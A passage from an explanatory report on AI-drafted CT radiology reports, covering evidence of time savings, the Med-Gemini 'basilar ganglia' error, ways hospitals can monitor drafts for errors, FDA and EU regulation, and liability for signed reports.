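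Liu and colleagues suggest that radiologists need time to get used to the software, and that the more senior staff at Beijing Anzhen adapted faster. Tsinghua Changgung has no second-year data, so nobody can tell whether it would have caught up. The pandemic is another possible explanation, because it may have changed which patients had chest CT much more than which had head CT. Difference-in-differences can't remove a change that affects one group more than the other. Liu and colleagues left out the months they considered most disrupted, but they still call the comparison group imperfect.

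Time savings also depended on radiologists' experience in Rotterdam, where researchers compared 39,323 chest CT examinations from before and after the introduction of a different nodule program. Hall (2026) reports in *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* that the median reporting time fell from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes. Chest radiologists saved 25% of their reporting time, but general radiologists saved only 2.6%. A hospital therefore can't assume that it will save as much time as another did, even with similar software.

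Neither study measured accuracy. Liu and colleagues cite their earlier analysis of the Beijing software, which found better nodule detection and a modest early rise in false positives.

### The "basilar ganglia" in Google's CT report

The best-documented public error in a generated CT report comes from a research paper, not a hospital. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (Google, May 2024) presented Med-Gemini, a family of medical models, one of which wrote reports from head and neck CT volumes. A radiologist compared its reports on 92 scans with the original reports and judged that 53% would have led to the right care and 17% were at least as good as the original. Among the generated reports that would have led to the wrong care when the original would not have, about half missed a finding and the other half included an invented one, such as bleeding around the brain.

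The paper's example of a generated CT report included an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", meaning brain tissue that had died in an earlier stroke. No structure has that name; the *basal ganglia* are groups of nerve cells deep in the brain that help control movement, and the *basilar artery* supplies the brainstem. The next sentence of the draft reported no infarction, which contradicts the finding unless the reader assumes it refers only to new strokes.

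Bryan Moore, a neurologist and AI researcher, noticed the wrong term, "basilar" instead of "basal", early in Google's promotion of the paper, according to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025). He told Google on LinkedIn and contacted the researchers directly. Google then corrected the word in its blog post without saying so, and its employees told Moore it was a typo. After Moore publicly criticised the silent edit, Google restored the original output and added an explanation. The caption in the blog post, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), now says that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription that the model learned from its training data, and that the report's meaning is unchanged.

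The paper itself still contained the error when The Verge published its account in August 2025. A Google spokesperson pointed out that the model had found a real abnormality that the original radiologist missed, and had only misnamed it. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the error was much more likely to be a hallucination than a typo.

Google's explanation is plausible, because radiologists usually dictate their reports and speech recognition confuses similar words. If it is right, the model reproduced a human mistake from old reports. Any hospital that retrains a generator on its own signed reports faces the same risk, because errors that radiologists leave in the drafts become training data. Most doctors would probably have understood the phrase, so the wrong word might have done little harm. But more than 50 authors and the medical professionals who reviewed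 the paper before publication missed the error, which was in a report that Google had chosen to display. A simple program that compares anatomical terms with a medical dictionary would have flagged it.

### What a lack of reported harm shows

The Med-Gemini case also shows how poorly incident databases measure harm to patients. AI Incident Database's *Google Healthcare AI Model Med‑Gemini Allegedly Produces Non‑Existent 'Basilar Ganglia' Term* records it as incident 1164. The entry lists patients "whose care could be affected" among those allegedly harmed, although no patient's treatment depended on the report. Its automatic classification places the error after deployment, but Google had described Med-Gemini as a research model that was not for sale. The entry is based on a single news article, published 15 months after the paper. OECD's *Google's Med-Gemini AI Hallucinates Nonexistent Brain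 Structure in Medical Paper* (2025), an entry in another public monitor, also describes only potential harm.

A news search turns up no patient harmed by a generated CT report. That is weak evidence of safety, and a news search is no substitute for a systematic check of incident databases and the reports that manufacturers send to regulators. Few hospitals seem to use such drafts so far, and most harm would never become public. Here is an invented example:

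| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Signed CT reports that began as drafts | 100,000 |
| Reports that still contain a significant error from the draft (2%) | 2,000 |
| Errors that harm the patient (5%) | 100 |
| Harmful errors that someone later discovers (30%) | 30 |
| Discovered errors that someone traces to the draft (10%) | 3 |
| Traced errors that become public (10%) | 0.3 |

In this example 100 patients suffer harm, and the most likely number of public cases is zero. The absence of reports would be stronger evidence of safety if hospitals routinely traced errors back to drafts and published what they found. Tracing requires the original draft, because the signed report doesn't show whether an omission came from the draft or from the radiologist.

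New reporting channels may help. In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). But the number of incident reports depends on how many people know about the network and take the time to file one. A rise in the first year might mean only that more hospitals had joined. To estimate an error rate, ECRI would also need to know how many AI-assisted diagnostic reports those hospitals had produced.

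### Edits to drafts

A hospital therefore has to look for errors itself, and the easiest data to collect are the changes radiologists make to drafts. Northwestern's X-ray system stored every draft, whether the radiologist used it, the final report and the time taken. Huang and colleagues found a median of 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays. These figures are a poor measure of safety because a radiologist can reword ten words about normal lungs without changing any facts, while deleting just the "no" from "no free air" may lead to surgery. A useful log has to sort edits by finding and urgency, as RadMatch does when it compares two reports.

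*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) records how radiologists at a Singapore hospital edited AI-suggested findings for 1,054 chest X-rays. The software suggested findings from a list of ten, and radiologists accepted or rejected each one. They removed at least one suggestion in 46.7% of cases, and in 3.1% they added a finding that the software had not flagged.

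These numbers have two possible explanations. The software may raise many false alarms and miss very little, or radiologists may be good at rejecting false suggestions and poor at noticing findings that the software left out. The edit log alone doesn't show which is right. Sridharan and colleagues have the data to partly answer this, because the same eight radiologists had read the same X-rays without AI at least four weeks earlier. If a finding appears in a radiologist's report without AI but not in the one with AI, the software may have led the radiologist to miss it.

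The same ambiguity makes a falling edit rate hard to interpret. Suppose that in the first month 20% of drafts contain a significant error and radiologists correct nine in ten of them. A year later, the share of drafts with a significant correction has halved:

| | Drafts with an error | Errors corrected | Drafts with a correction | Signed reports still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 20% | 90% | 18% | 2% |
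| A year later, if the drafts improved | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| A year later, if checking declined | 20% | 45% | 9% | 11% |

The last two rows have identical edit logs, but one hospital has become safer and the other much more dangerous. Automation bias could cause the increase in danger, especially after months of mostly correct drafts.

Edits can also decline for reasons unrelated to errors. Northwestern's X-ray generator receives the name of the radiologist who will read the scan, so it could learn that person's favourite phrases. Radiologists would then change fewer words even if the drafts were no more accurate.

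Reporting time also doesn't show how carefully radiologists checked the images. In the Singapore study, the median reporting time for X-rays that the software classed as normal fell from two minutes to 12 seconds. The software removed the work of typing a normal report, but a radiologist who barely looked at the image would also finish in 12 seconds.

### Independent re-reading

To tell whether the drafts have improved or radiologists are checking them less carefully, the hospital needs a second radiologist to interpret a random sample of scans without seeing the draft or the signed report. The second radiologist should then compare all three versions. This gives the error rates of the drafts and the signed reports, and the share of draft errors that the first radiologist caught.

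Aidoc's blinded test of its own product covered more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, which suggests that re-reading is possible on a large scale. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* that drafts reduced significant discrepancies on chest X-ray too, by 31%. Yesil cautions that fewer report errors do not guarantee better outcomes for patients.

Most hospitals will have to manage with much smaller samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in significant errors from 2% to 4%, a hospital would need to re-read about 1,140 reports from before the change and 1,140 from after it, which would take almost two years at 100 reports a month. Small practices would struggle even with that. Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, mentions a recent interview in which the physician Nina Kottler discussed whether private practices can monitor AI effectively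 after launch.

Software can make re-reading more efficient by choosing some of the cases. Carey's *Large radiology practice likes generative AI report tool* describes a practice that ran a chest X-ray generator on all its new studies for two weeks. A second program compared the generated reports with the radiologists' reports on 155 findings, and radiologists found the tool useful for quality assurance. A hospital could send the disagreements to a second radiologist, but this works only if the first radiologist did not start from the same generator's draft.

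Hospitals should re-read a random sample of cases, including those where the radiologist signed the software's draft without changes. A finding that both the software and the radiologist missed is most likely to be in one of these unchanged drafts.

### Later diagnoses, subgroups and versions

Some errors are discovered only when the patient's illness develops. A hospital can search its records for cancers, operations and emergency readmissions in the months after a CT scan and check whether the disease was already visible. Huang and colleagues describe two similar cases involving X-rays, both of patients with air around the lung. A preliminary reading missed it in one patient, who left the emergency department and came back after a senior radiologist noticed it six hours later. The other patient's team learned of it only after the patient's oxygen level dropped, 11 hours after the X-ray.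 In both cases the software had flagged the problem and the humans were late, but the same search would also reveal findings that an AI's draft had left out.

This check has the advantage that it does not rely only on rereading the same scan. However, it is slow and misses patients who go to another hospital. Reviewers also know what disease to look for, which makes a faint lesion seem more obvious than it was.

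A hospital should break its results down by scanner, body region and patient group, because an average can hide a serious local failure. If one scanner supplies 5% of the scans and a new setting raises its rate of wrong reports from 2% to 10%, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.4%. A random sample would include too few scans from small groups, so the hospital should re-read extra scans from them and report those results separately.

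To find the cause of a change, the hospital needs the log of software versions that Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend and, for an agent, its traces. It should also store each request, because the wording can change the model's answer. Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, told The Verge that Google's MedGemma interpreted an X-ray of a patient's ribs correctly when the question included the patient's age and gender, but described a normal chest when asked only what it saw.

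### When to switch the software off

A hospital should decide before launch which results would make it stop using the drafts. Otherwise the people who bought the software, or who depend on the time it saves, will have to make that decision under pressure.

The rule could have two parts. For rare and dangerous failures, such as a report for the wrong patient or a description of a scan that never reached the software, one confirmed case is enough reason to stop until someone finds the cause. For ordinary errors, the rule needs a threshold that allows for chance. Suppose the hospital re-reads 100 signed reports a month and normally finds significant errors in two. If it stops whenever it finds six or more, it will stop by mistake in about one month in 60. But if the true error rate triples to 6%, the rule will trigger in only slightly more than half of the months. Adding up results over several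 months makes smaller changes easier to detect but slows the response.

If the records show that the problem is confined to one scanner or type of examination, the hospital can stop the AI drafts for only that scanner or examination. Radiologists go back to their normal templates while the drafts are off, so the department needs enough staff to work without the time savings. Before turning the drafts on again, the hospital should test the corrected version of the agent on the local scans it held back for testing and on the cases that caused the stop.

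## What regulators ask for and who answers for the report

A hospital can set its own conditions for using AI drafts, but in most countries a company needs a regulator's permission to sell the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared many programs that look for particular diseases on CT, but apparently none that drafts the report. Its rules for the existing programs show what evidence it expects and why they are a poor fit for a drafting tool.

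### How the FDA classes CT software

The FDA classifies software by what its maker intends it to do. Most imaging software gets *510(k) clearance*, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If no such product exists, the company can apply for *De Novo* review, which creates a new device type with its own requirements.

The federal regulations (eCFR) define two relevant types of software. *Triage software* alerts doctors to an urgent scan, but does not direct them to a spot in the image or remove any scan from the reading queue. *Detection and diagnosis software* shows the doctor whether a finding is present, where it is and what it looks like. It does not replace the doctor's own complete review.

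The products cleared so far do much less than the drafting systems from the same companies. The drafting system that a2z tested on abdominal CT checks for 63 findings, while the company's cleared triage product covers seven, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage*. Aidoc's cleared product for body CT is also triage software, and the company was still developing automated drafts when it announced the clearance (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

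The FDA treats software differently if it only summarises what a radiologist has found. Software that analyses images directly is still a medical device, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. A product built like RadAgent would be a device even though RadAgent's language model handles only text, because its findings come from tools that analyse the scan.

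It is less clear who needs permission when one company sells a model and another turns it into a product. This could happen with the chest CT model that HOPPR offers to development teams. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, part of the practice Radiology Partners, has asked the FDA to clarify the question. AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation* summarises Mosaic's argument that a vision-language model marketed for diagnosis is a medical device even if the buyer trains it further. Mosaic has a commercial interest in the answer because its unit Cognita develops report-drafting software.

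### Breakthrough designation is not clearance

Three companies have announced that their drafting software has *breakthrough device designation*. The designation gives a company more regular contact with the FDA, priority review and sometimes a more flexible trial design, but does not allow it to sell the product. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reports that the FDA does not usually explain why a device qualified. The designation is therefore poor evidence that the software works.

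Cognita's designation, in March 2026, was for chest X-ray. Aidoc announced one for First Read in June, also for chest X-ray. Palmer notes that it applies to the detection and description of four life-threatening findings. The planned product would draft text for more than 100 findings, according to Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*. Aidoc has also tested First Read on CT, but this designation does not cover that use.

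Harrison.ai announced its designation in late November 2026. The main text of the press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), does not name a scan type, so it is unclear whether the designation covers CT. The company already had three designations for CT products, and it said in *Harrison.ai Redefines CT Imaging AI with Three FDA Breakthrough Designations* (2025) that one of the models behind them also powered its drafting software. This suggests that the company wants its software to draft CT reports, but doesn't show that the FDA has designated a product for that purpose.

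Harrison.ai's drafting software is for investigational use only. The company reports that drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot reader study (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%). It also reports that, in an internal test on 14 types of finding that need action, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

The 63% figure measures only the possible benefit. Suppose radiologists working alone find 950 of 1,000 abnormalities and miss 50. The drafts would contain about 32 of those 50. But if the drafts left out 95 of the 950, and radiologists relying on them overlooked a third of those 95, the roughly 32 new misses would cancel the gain. To judge the software, a hospital would need to know how many findings radiologists miss when they work with the drafts.

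According to the Harrison.ai release, only 16% of designated devices have received FDA marketing authorization, although recently designated ones have had little time to get it.

As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have cleared a tool that drafts CT reports. Palmer wrote in June that the FDA had authorized none of the drafting tools, and that radiology practices were using them in research approved by ethics boards. In Europe, Harrison.ai sells chest CT software with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai launches CT Chest software* describes it as helping clinicians identify 167 features, which is closer to detection than to drafting a full report.

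### Rules built for one disease at a time

The requirements for detection and diagnosis software are the closest existing guide to what the FDA might ask of a drafter. The left column summarises them, and the right column applies them to CT drafts:

| Requirement in the eCFR | What it would mean for a CT drafter |
|---|---|
| Describe the patients, the users and how they should read the scan | Name the body regions, say whether contrast scans are included, and say when the radiologist opens the draft |
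| Measure the software's performance alone, including sensitivity and specificity | Test the raw drafts, finding by finding |
| Show that the intended users detect or diagnose better with it | Run a reader study that includes residents if residents will use it |
| Test enough cases from important subgroups to give confidence intervals | Report results by disease, patient group and scanner |
| State on the label when the device may fail | List the findings and scan types the drafts do not cover |

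The reader requirement could be a problem for a product whose main benefit is speed, because it requires the company to show better detection or diagnosis. In most CT reader studies so far, the clearest gain has been in time.

The larger problem is the number of findings. A company that sells a program for detecting lung clots can collect scans with and without clots and measure how often the program is right. But a program that drafts reports can name any abnormality in free text, along with its size, side, severity and change over time. Louis Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, told Palmer that testing every finding would be "infeasible".

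Ruling out a miss rate above 1 in 100 takes roughly 300 positive cases per disease, so a test of 100 findings would need about 30,000, though a patient with several findings counts as several cases. For the rarest diseases, there may be no hospital group with 300 positive scans. The company would also have to measure false positives for every finding.

A company could make the task manageable by limiting the drafts to a list of tested findings. The radiologist would then have to know what is not on the list, because a draft that omits the adrenal glands looks the same whether they are normal or outside the software's scope. The limit would also remove one of the main attractions of free text, its ability to include rare diseases for which nobody has built a separate program.

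### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency wrote that the range of possible inputs and outputs "may be too large" for traditional testing, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). The paper has 26 questions for the public and changes no rules. Patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

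Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) describes two scales that the FDA suggests for judging risk. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting without supervision. The second is how much harm follows if someone relies on a wrong output. A draft CT report that a radiologist edits would probably rank lower on the first scale than a report that goes straight to the referring doctor. Both would rank high on the second scale if they covered lung clots or internal bleeding.

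Instead of testing every possible output, the FDA would test a set of skills, much as medical schools examine students on a sample of cases. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies apply for clearance, lists ten such areas. They include:

- whether the answers stay the same over repeated runs and reworded requests;
- whether the software expresses uncertainty when it should;
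- whether results hold up across patient groups;
- whether an agent notices a tool's error and stops for a human before an irreversible step.

The FDA would apply these tests to the finished product as configured for use, not to the language model alone. RadAgent's developers have published results for only some of them, and none on repeated runs or faulty tool output.

The next step would be confirmation on real cases. One option is *shadow deployment*, in which the software drafts reports on current patients but nobody treating them sees the drafts. This can safely measure drafting errors at a new hospital, but it can't measure automation bias because no radiologist edits the drafts. A CT drafter would therefore still need a reader study or a trial.

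The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For CT drafts this would be risky unless independent radiologists re-read a large sample, because patients would be exposed to any new errors until the re-reading revealed them.

There is little precedent for monitoring the accuracy of imaging AI after launch. The FDA's special controls for detection and diagnosis software do not require manufacturers to keep measuring it, although manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries they learn of. In *Narrow vs Generative AI*, a set of slides for an FDA advisory committee in November 2024, Dreyer described the monitoring of older imaging AI as "none".

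### Which updates need a new review

A company with 510(k) clearance for a device needs a new clearance if it makes a major change to the intended use or a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Smaller changes need only internal tests and records. Alternatively, the company can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. The FDA reviews the plan with the original product, and the company can then make those changes without a new application.

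In June 2026, the FDA published a device type for software that measures structures on medical images and has a predetermined change control plan. eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* requires the company to document the planned changes, their risks and the tests they must pass. The label must include a version history and explain how users will learn of changes. This device type does not cover software that drafts reports, but it is a useful model for regulating it.

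Here is how the same principles might apply to a commercial agent with ten tools. The right column is an interpretation, as the FDA has not ruled on such a product:

| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Faster code that produces identical reports | Internal test and record |
| Retraining the disease classifier on more scans, with the same labels | Could be in the plan, if the whole agent is tested again |
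| New wording in the agent's instructions | The same, since new wording can change findings |
| A different model for writing the first draft | New review, unless the plan describes the replacement in detail |
| Adding lung clots on contrast CT | New review, because the intended use has changed |

Testing only the changed tool would not be enough, because an agent trained with one version may use the next one badly. A company also cannot test every combination, since two versions of each of ten tools make 1,024 possible agents. A workable plan would be to approve complete releases, each with a fixed version of every tool, model and prompt.

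The plan also needs a fixed standard for comparison. If it allows each update's sensitivity to be up to one percentage point below the previous version's, ten updates could each pass while sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%. Comparing every release with the version the FDA reviewed would prevent this. The company would also need new test scans from time to time.

Changes made by a supplier are harder to control. If the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, that company could replace the model without telling the device maker. Innolitics reports that the FDA asks how to handle such updates. The obvious safeguard is a contract that fixes the model version, backed by regular tests on the same scans to detect unannounced changes.

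Harrison.ai had petitioned the FDA for a much larger exemption, which would have let manufacturers skip 510(k) review for several types of radiology AI under certain conditions. The agency refused in April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the petition relied partly on radiologists to notice when a change made the software worse. The FDA replied that the true diagnosis is often unknown until a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis. The experiments on automation bias support the FDA on this point.

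### What the European Union requires

In the European Union, a report drafter needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. Software that provides information for diagnosis is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in the patient's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A drafter that covers lung clots would therefore probably fall in one of the higher classes. For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer before the product can go on sale.

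European law emphasizes monitoring after launch more than the FDA's special controls do. The manufacturer must have a plan for collecting data and must regularly update a safety report, at least once a year for class IIb and III devices. These requirements don't guarantee that anyone re-reads scans, so the value of the data depends on the plan.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. Under its human-oversight article, the manufacturer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Letting radiologists delete the draft would meet only part of this requirement. They also need to know which findings the software often omits, and few systems that draft CT reports have had the testing needed to find out.

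These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the date to August 2, 2028, at the latest. Either way, as of December 2026, the Medical Device Regulation applies to AI agents that draft CT reports, but these duties do not yet.

### Who answers for a signed report

The radiologist who signs the report is responsible for it, whether the first draft came from a resident, a template or an AI. Companies stress this too. In its release, Harrison.ai says a radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report. The signature shows that the radiologist accepted the text, but it doesn't prove that they searched the whole scan.

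Radiology societies have commented more on the regulation of AI in general than on AI-drafted CT reports. In the debate over Harrison.ai's petition, Dana Smetherman, chief executive of the American College of Radiology (ACR), wrote that members wanted patient safety to remain the FDA's highest priority. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* also quotes a warning that companies with little regulatory experience might make poor decisions about exemptions. The ACR's comments discuss restricting such software to sites that train their staff and to users who can interpret the images without it. The second condition is essential for CT drafts, because users need to be able to read the scan themselves to find what a draft omits.

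Some radiologists worry about how drafting models affect their work. Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten of these models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring and locating findings. She also asked whether doctors dilute their expertise when they accept a mediocre report.

No court seems to have published a decision about an AI-drafted CT report, so the evidence on liability comes mostly from experiments. In a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so the result indicates the direction of the effect but not how often real juries would side with the patient.

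If courts follow the same pattern, a radiologist takes a greater legal risk by deleting a true finding from a draft than by overlooking one that the draft omits. This could encourage radiologists to keep doubtful findings and order more scans, as two readers in the brain aneurysm study said they would. It would also give them little extra reason to search for omissions, which are probably the more dangerous errors in CT drafts.

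A hospital needs to store the AI's drafts to trace errors, but the drafts can also be evidence in court that the AI found a tumour and the radiologist removed the finding from the report. Deleting the drafts would protect the hospital but destroy its best safety data. A better defence is to record why a radiologist rejected an urgent finding.

The manufacturer may share liability if its product was defective. New EU rules explicitly treat software as a product, and apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. This may be hard to prove for a draft CT report, because the radiologist had a chance to correct the error before signing.

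### Whether normal CT reports could go out unreviewed

The first argument for unreviewed reports is that they could reduce delays. A study cited in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) found that waiting times for outpatient imaging results in the US more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. If software could safely report the normal scans, radiologists would have more time for patients who need treatment. Supporters can also point out that radiologists themselves miss findings, and that glancing at each of a hundred normal drafts may add little protection.

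In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a CE mark for ChestLink, which reports some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist and leaves the rest for a doctor. This approach is harder to apply to CT, which covers more organs and shows many more small abnormalities, so fewer scans are entirely normal and there is more to miss.

Whether it could be safe depends mainly on how often the software clears a patient who needs care. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 patients have a finding that needs action, and the software clears half of the other 6,000:

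| Patients needing action whom the software wrongly clears | Unreviewed reports | Wrong reports among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,040 | 40 (1.3%) |
| 5% | 3,200 | 200 (6.3%) |
| 10% | 3,400 | 400 (11.8%) |

In the first row, radiologists would be spared almost a third of the scans, and the error rate would be near the low end of the range found in audits of their own CT reports. But those audits cover all reports, and the right comparison is with reports that radiologists call normal. The kind of error matters as much as the rate, because forty missed cancers are more serious than forty missed kidney stones.

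The published CT report generators fall far short of the first row, since even the best one in the RadMatch comparison detected well under half of the significant findings. A program built only to recognise normal scans could do much better because it can pass every doubtful case to a radiologist, but it would need its own tests for each dangerous disease.

Existing FDA device types do not allow software to report on scans without a doctor's review. Triage software may not take a scan out of the queue, and detection software may not replace a doctor's review, so a company would probably need a new device type. The AI Act's human-oversight article requires that someone be able to monitor the system and intervene, but it does not explicitly require a doctor to approve each report. If reports go out unread, the person monitoring the system would need regular results from radiologists who read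 a random sample of the scans it cleared.

The strongest objection to releasing normal reports without review is that the software may miss a patient's disease. A radiologist who has to sign a draft can still catch an omission before the report goes out. If nobody reviews a normal report, the referring doctor may see no reason to look again, and the error may be discovered only when the patient returns with worse symptoms. A hospital could limit the danger by starting with outpatients who have a recent normal CT for comparison and by having a radiologist read every cleared scan within a few days. That would shorten the wait for results but save no radiologist time, so it makes sense only as a way to collect evidence before anyone removes the later check.
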